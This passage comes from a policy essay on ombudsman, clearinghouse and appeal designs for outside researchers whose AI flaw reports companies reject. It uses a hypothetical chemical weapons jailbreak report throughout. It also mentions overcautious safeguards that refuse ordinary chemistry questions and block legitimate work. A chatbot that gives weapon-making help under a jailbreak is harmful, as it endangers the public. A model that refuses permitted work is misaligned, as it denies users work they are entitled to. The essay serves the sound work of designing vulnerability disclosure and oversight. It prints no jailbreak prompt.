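Advance vetting would also spare companies much of the work of reviewing applications, which some already struggle to answer. But a company could choose only a few friendly partners and leave out its critics. Researchers without an institution, such as Kuszmar, might find nobody willing to take responsibility for their work and would then have to rely on the appeal.

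## Proposals for an independent ombudsman or clearinghouse

A safe harbor might protect a researcher from legal action, but it doesn't make the company reconsider her report. Several groups have proposed independent bodies that could review such reports or put pressure on the company. Only a few of the proposals are for an ombudsman, and those would mainly serve people harmed by automated decisions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave designed their clearinghouse for researchers, but it could not order a company to fix a problem.

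### Four designs with different powers

The proposed bodies differ mainly in what they could do with a report like Dana's, which described a chemical weapons jailbreak and which the company closed as out of scope.

| Design | What it does | Existing example | What Dana would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ombudsman | Investigates a complaint and recommends or orders a remedy | Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service | A decision on her case |
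| Clearinghouse | Grades flaws and sends them to every affected company | CERT/CC, in part | An independent grade and help with publication |
| Incident database | Records harm and near misses | AI Incident Database | At most, a public entry |
| Investigation board | Studies why a serious accident happened | US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) | Probably nothing unless someone used the jailbreak |

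An ombudsman usually examines how an organization treated someone, while a clearinghouse examines the flaw itself. The company followed its published rules when it closed Dana's report, so an ombudsman who could only check whether it had followed them would find nothing wrong. To help her, the ombudsman would also need the power to decide whether the result was reasonable.

Databases and investigation boards usually start with an event. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) distinguish issues, which are conditions that could lead to harm, from incidents, which are events that caused or could have caused harm. Dana's jailbreak is an issue until someone tries to use it. They also doubt that independent databases do much to hold companies responsible beyond raising public awareness.

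### The proposals for an ombudsman

The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed an AI ombudsman in a 2022 white paper. According to Route Fifty's *Make AI accountable by adding redress tools, researchers say*, the ombudsman would investigate and resolve complaints. It would also keep a public record of AI incidents so that companies could learn from each other's mistakes.

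The white paper grew out of cases in which AI had harmed particular people. Ogunleye (2023), in *Artificial intelligence's redress problem*, describes a Michigan system that increased accusations of unemployment fraud fivefold. About 90% of the accusations turned out to be wrong, but thousands of people had already lost money from their wages or bank accounts. Someone who lost money this way has an obvious complaint and an obvious remedy, which is to get it back.

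Dana hasn't lost anything. But Ogunleye also wants universities, research institutes and consumer groups to be able to bring "general interest" complaints, so Dana's university might bring one using her evidence. Ogunleye doesn't say in the article whether companies would have to obey the ombudsman or who would pay for the office.

Ogunleye also suggests that AI companies create internal ombudsman services. These could respond quickly, but the company would employ the person deciding whether it had made a mistake.

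Masaar's *Redress and Remedy* also calls for an AI ombudsman service to investigate and resolve complaints. Boris Chernyshov, a deputy speaker of Russia's lower house of parliament, made a newer proposal for an ombudsman in a March 2026 letter to the country's digital development minister. According to www1.ru (2026), the ombudsman could take complaints from individuals and organizations about decisions made with AI, analyze errors, help settle disputes before they reach court and advise government bodies. Those tasks suggest that the office would mediate and advise rather than give companies orders.

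### Proposals for something close to an ombudsman

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want their clearinghouse to do four jobs:

- Take reports all year from users and researchers, after checking who they are.
- Grade the reports using a standard written with input from all the leading developers, with outside specialists checking answers that look dangerous.
- Notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo that allows reasonable time for a fix.
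- Help researchers publish afterwards, pay them a bounty funded by the developers and publish statistics on how long fixes take.

With such a clearinghouse, somebody outside xAI would have read and graded Barton-Cooper's report. But xAI could still have refused to change Grok, because the clearinghouse could use only its grades and publicity to persuade a company.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave separately propose an appeals process for programs in which companies still grade reports themselves. An independent expert would reassess a report using the company's published criteria. The company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the decision in published statistics. Of these proposals, this comes closest to an ombudsman for outside researchers, and it wouldn't require a new organization.

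However, the appeal is only possible if the company has graded the report, and xAI never graded Barton-Cooper's. One solution would be to treat silence as a rejection after a set number of days. The essay also doesn't specify who would choose the expert. If the company did, the review could have the same weakness as the assessment of the Fable 5 report that Anthropic requested from Moussouris.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, proposes collecting mandatory incident reports from certain organizations, voluntary reports from individuals and groups, and citizen reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. Outside researchers could use the voluntary and citizen channels. An independent agency would investigate significant incidents and recommend safety measures, but nobody would settle a researcher's dispute with a company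 over a rejected report.

In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously, according to TIME. The signatories asked AI companies to create an anonymous process for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise". That organization might be qualified to assess Dana's jailbreak too, but only current and former employees could use the process.

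The British proposals call for regulators. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) calls for a single independent body that would be the central contact point for concerns about AI and could punish wrongdoing. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, reports that the body could also take systems off the market. Dana could report her jailbreak to it, but the committee's announcement doesn't mention a duty to decide individual complaints.

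The campaign organization Open Rights Group wants an independent authority that could block AI deployments and require audits, according to MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026). Its proposal focuses on AI in public services and avoids relying on complaints. Mackenzie-Gray Scott argues in *AI and the Public Sector* (2026) that the public shouldn't have to recognize and challenge harmful systems. This is a good argument against making an ombudsman the only safeguard, but a weaker one against hearing complaints from researchers, who have chosen to look for flaws.

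Britain is unlikely to create either body soon. The government made no commitments by its deadline for answering the committee, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement on safeguards before it introduces a dedicated AI law.

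| Proposal | Is it an ombudsman? | Could Dana use it? | Power over the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley white paper | Yes | Perhaps through her university | Unclear |
| Masaar | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Chernyshov's letter | Yes | Unclear, since it concerns decisions made with AI | Apparently advisory |
| Clearinghouse | No | Yes | Grades and publicity |
| Appeal to an independent expert | Close | Yes, once the company has graded her report | Leadership must approve any refusal |
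| CSET | No | She could report but wouldn't get a ruling | Recommendations after incidents |
| Letter from AI company staff | No | No | None stated |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights | No, a regulator | She could raise a concern | Penalties and removal from the market |
| Open Rights Group | No, a regulator | No clear role | Audits and blocked deployments |

### How similar bodies work in finance and transportation

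Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service can make decisions that firms must obey. A bank or insurer usually has eight weeks to answer a complaint. If it rejects the complaint or misses the deadline, the customer can go to the service for free, normally within six months of the firm's final answer. The service can demand documents from the firm. The service's final decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it, and a customer who rejects it can still go to court. The service received about 300,000 complaints in the year to March 2025.

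This system covers regulated financial firms, so most AI complaints fall outside it. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints* warns that people who get bad financial advice from AI platforms probably can't turn to the Service for help. Its remedies also differ from what Dana needs. A bank can refund one customer without changing its app, but an AI company can't fix a jailbreak for Dana alone.

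Since 1975, NASA has run the confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines. The system is meant for learning about hazards rather than settling disputes. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally can't use them to punish anyone. Wei and Heim report that the system has received more than two million reports. They think people trust NASA partly because it doesn't regulate airlines.

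US railroads tried to copy this system, also with NASA's help, but only 23 of about 800 companies took part. Some later left because they thought the program was ineffective. A voluntary AI clearinghouse could also struggle to attract and keep members, although a handful would cover most users because few companies develop leading models.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transportation accidents but can't order companies to change anything. Companies still cooperate, partly because taking part gives them access to information about the accident. US law requires the transportation secretary to answer each NTSB recommendation to the department within 90 days. A similar rule could require AI companies to answer an advisory ombudsman's recommendations, even when they reject them.

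Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine US industries, including nuclear power, pharmaceuticals and health care, and found that eight had systems beyond independent databases. Few systems tried both to learn from mistakes and to punish them, because people report more openly when they don't fear punishment. Fear of punishment is less of a problem for outside researchers, who are reporting somebody else's product. But an ombudsman would also need the company's records, and the threat of a fine would give the company another reason not to document risks.

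### Access, evidence, authority and deadlines

An ombudsman that accepted complaints only from people harmed by AI would miss most of the flaws that researchers find. It might also hear from few victims. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of consumers with a product problem had told the seller or service provider, and only 10% had told a government agency. It might be better to accept complaints from anyone who has reported the flaw to the company and can explain how to reproduce it.

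Some researchers will want to stay anonymous. Anonymity encourages people to report but makes it harder to ask them questions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the clearinghouse to check identities. The office could keep the researcher's name from the company, though the company might still identify the researcher's account from an unusual prompt.

An ombudsman would also want to know whether other users have tried the same attack, what the company's own tests found, and why its analyst closed the report. It would have to rely mostly on Dana's evidence if it had no right to see the company's records.

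The right to ask for records may not be enough if the rules are vague. Wei and Heim describe US car manufacturers that gave regulators confusing answers when it was unclear which defect documents the companies had to hand over. One denied a safety problem and later recalled cars for it. An AI ombudsman would therefore need a specific list of records it can request, such as triage notes, test results and changes to the model since the report.

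An advisory office could start as soon as a few companies agreed to cooperate. Binding decisions would require a law or a contract, and companies would want a right to appeal. A contract would be quicker to arrange than a law, but the companies that ignore reports are the least likely to sign one.

The deadlines should depend on the danger. Eight weeks is reasonable for a dispute with a bank but too long for a working chemical weapons jailbreak. The office could give a company a few days to answer an urgent report and ask for temporary protection during the investigation. Fixing a flaw that requires retraining a model might take months, and the company would report its progress during that time.

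### One rejected report under an advisory and a binding design

Suppose Dana sends her rejected jailbreak report to an independent office through an encrypted form. She includes the prompt, the company's rejection, and the results of ten trials, nine of which succeeded.

The office repeats the attack 50 times and succeeds 44 times. A chemist reads a sample of the answers and finds that several would help someone make a weapon. The company replies that jailbreaks are out of scope and that the information is already public. The chemist searches for it and finds some of the steps, but not the corrections that the chatbot gave when the first attempt went wrong. The office concludes that the flaw is serious.

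Both designs can work the same way until the office needs the company's records or the company disagrees with the office's conclusion.

| Stage | Advisory office | Binding office |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the company's records | Company may refuse | Company must provide them |
| Finds the flaw serious | Recommends a fix within 14 days | Orders a fix within 14 days |
| Company disagrees | Leadership signs a refusal, which the office publishes without the prompt | Company must comply or appeal to a court |
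| Retest shows the flaw remains | Office publishes the result | Office can impose a fine or suspend the affected feature |

If the company accepts the advice, Dana gets the same result from either office, and the advisory one probably costs less. If the company refuses, the advisory office's published finding still helps her, because a journalist or regulator no longer has to rely on a student's word and the company has to explain why its leadership rejected an expert's conclusion. But people can keep using the jailbreak, and attackers learn from the finding that it exists.

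An office that can issue binding orders has to define a fix precisely enough to enforce it. Suppose it orders the company to reduce a jailbreak's success rate below 1%. After the change, the office runs the prompt 50 times, and the jailbreak fails every time. That is weak evidence, because a jailbreak that still worked 1% of the time would fail all 50 times about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). The office would need about 300 straight failures to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%. It should also test reworded versions of the prompt.

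The company could pass this test by refusing every question about chemistry. The order should also limit how many harmless questions the chatbot refuses, perhaps by comparing how often it refuses a set of ordinary chemistry questions before and after the change. Otherwise the change could also block more legitimate work, as the new safeguard for Fable 5 did.

A binding order about the assistant that occasionally recommends a dangerous dose of medicine would be harder to write, because the office would have to choose an acceptable error rate itself. Advice and public test results may work better in that case, at least until doctors and developers agree on a standard.

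### Funding and independence

Under Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal, developers would pay the bounties and help write the grading standard. A clearinghouse that depended on their money might hesitate to give a major contributor's model a bad grade. Wei and Heim similarly warn that copying the FAA's close relationship with airlines could give AI companies too much influence over their overseers.

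Financial firms also pay for the Financial Ombudsman Service, but through compulsory levies and case fees, so a bank can't stop paying because it dislikes a decision. An AI office could be funded the same way if a law required companies to contribute. Government funding would keep the office from depending on the companies, but Wei and Heim say regulators sometimes avoid collecting reports that could make them look bad. They think agencies without regulatory duties are under less pressure to avoid such reports.

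### Finding people who can judge the reports

A single clearinghouse would have trouble employing experts in chemical weapons, cyberattacks, medicine and discrimination. It could hire outside specialists for particular cases, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest, but many of the best may already work for AI companies. So it would need to publish reviewers' conflicts of interest and let the researcher or the company object to a reviewer.

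Governments already have some of the expertise an ombudsman would need. Before deciding a case, an ombudsman could ask Britain's AI Security Institute to test a jailbreak, though the Joint Committee on Human Rights notes that developers work with the institute only voluntarily.

### Floods of weak reports

Complaints to an ombudsman can increase quickly. Agence Europe's *Complaints to European Ombudsman jump by 54% in 2025* (2026) reports that the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, up from 2,264 the year before. The office thinks this was partly because AI tools recommended it to people looking for help. Inquiries rose by only 19%, to 492, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman* (2026). Much of the extra work therefore probably went into sorting complaints that didn't lead to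 an inquiry.

In April 2025 the Financial Ombudsman Service began charging professional representatives, such as claims management companies, £250 for each case after their first ten in a year. They get most of it back if the customer wins. An AI ombudsman could charge a similar fee to discourage firms from sending hundreds of AI-written reports, but individual researchers should be exempt. It could also require a working demonstration and run it automatically before anyone reads the report. This would work better for jailbreaks than for rare errors or bias.

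### Keeping dangerous findings secret

A clearinghouse would hold unpatched jailbreaks for many companies' models in one place, making it an attractive target for thieves. It would also share each report with several companies and government bodies, any of which could leak it. The risk is greatest for universal jailbreaks that work on several companies' models, which are also the flaws a clearinghouse would be most useful for.

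The office could reduce this risk by storing prompts separately from researchers' names and the harmful answers. The chemist in Dana's case needs to see the answers but not the prompt, while a company whose model isn't affected needs neither. The statistics could show that a serious flaw went unfixed for 40 days without revealing how it worked. Some risk would remain, but if Dana's report stayed inside one company, the others would get no warning.

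### Overlap with regulators

A new office could also make it harder to know where to complain. Britain already has at least 13 regulators with responsibilities for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. In US cybersecurity, poor coordination has led to some duplicate rules, with 22 federal agencies imposing at least 45 incident reporting requirements, according to a count cited by Wei and Heim.

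The US Coast Guard's National Response Center avoids some of this confusion by taking reports of oil spills, railroad accidents and suspicious activity at sea, then passing each one to the right agency. An AI ombudsman could similarly pass complaints to a data protection or medicines regulator when they belong there, and keep those that no regulator covers, such as Dana's jailbreak in Britain.

If the EU's AI Office ignores an AI safety report from someone living in the EU, that person can already complain about this to the European Ombudsman. The ombudsman could investigate and recommend that the AI Office reply, but couldn't force it to reply or require the AI company to change its model.
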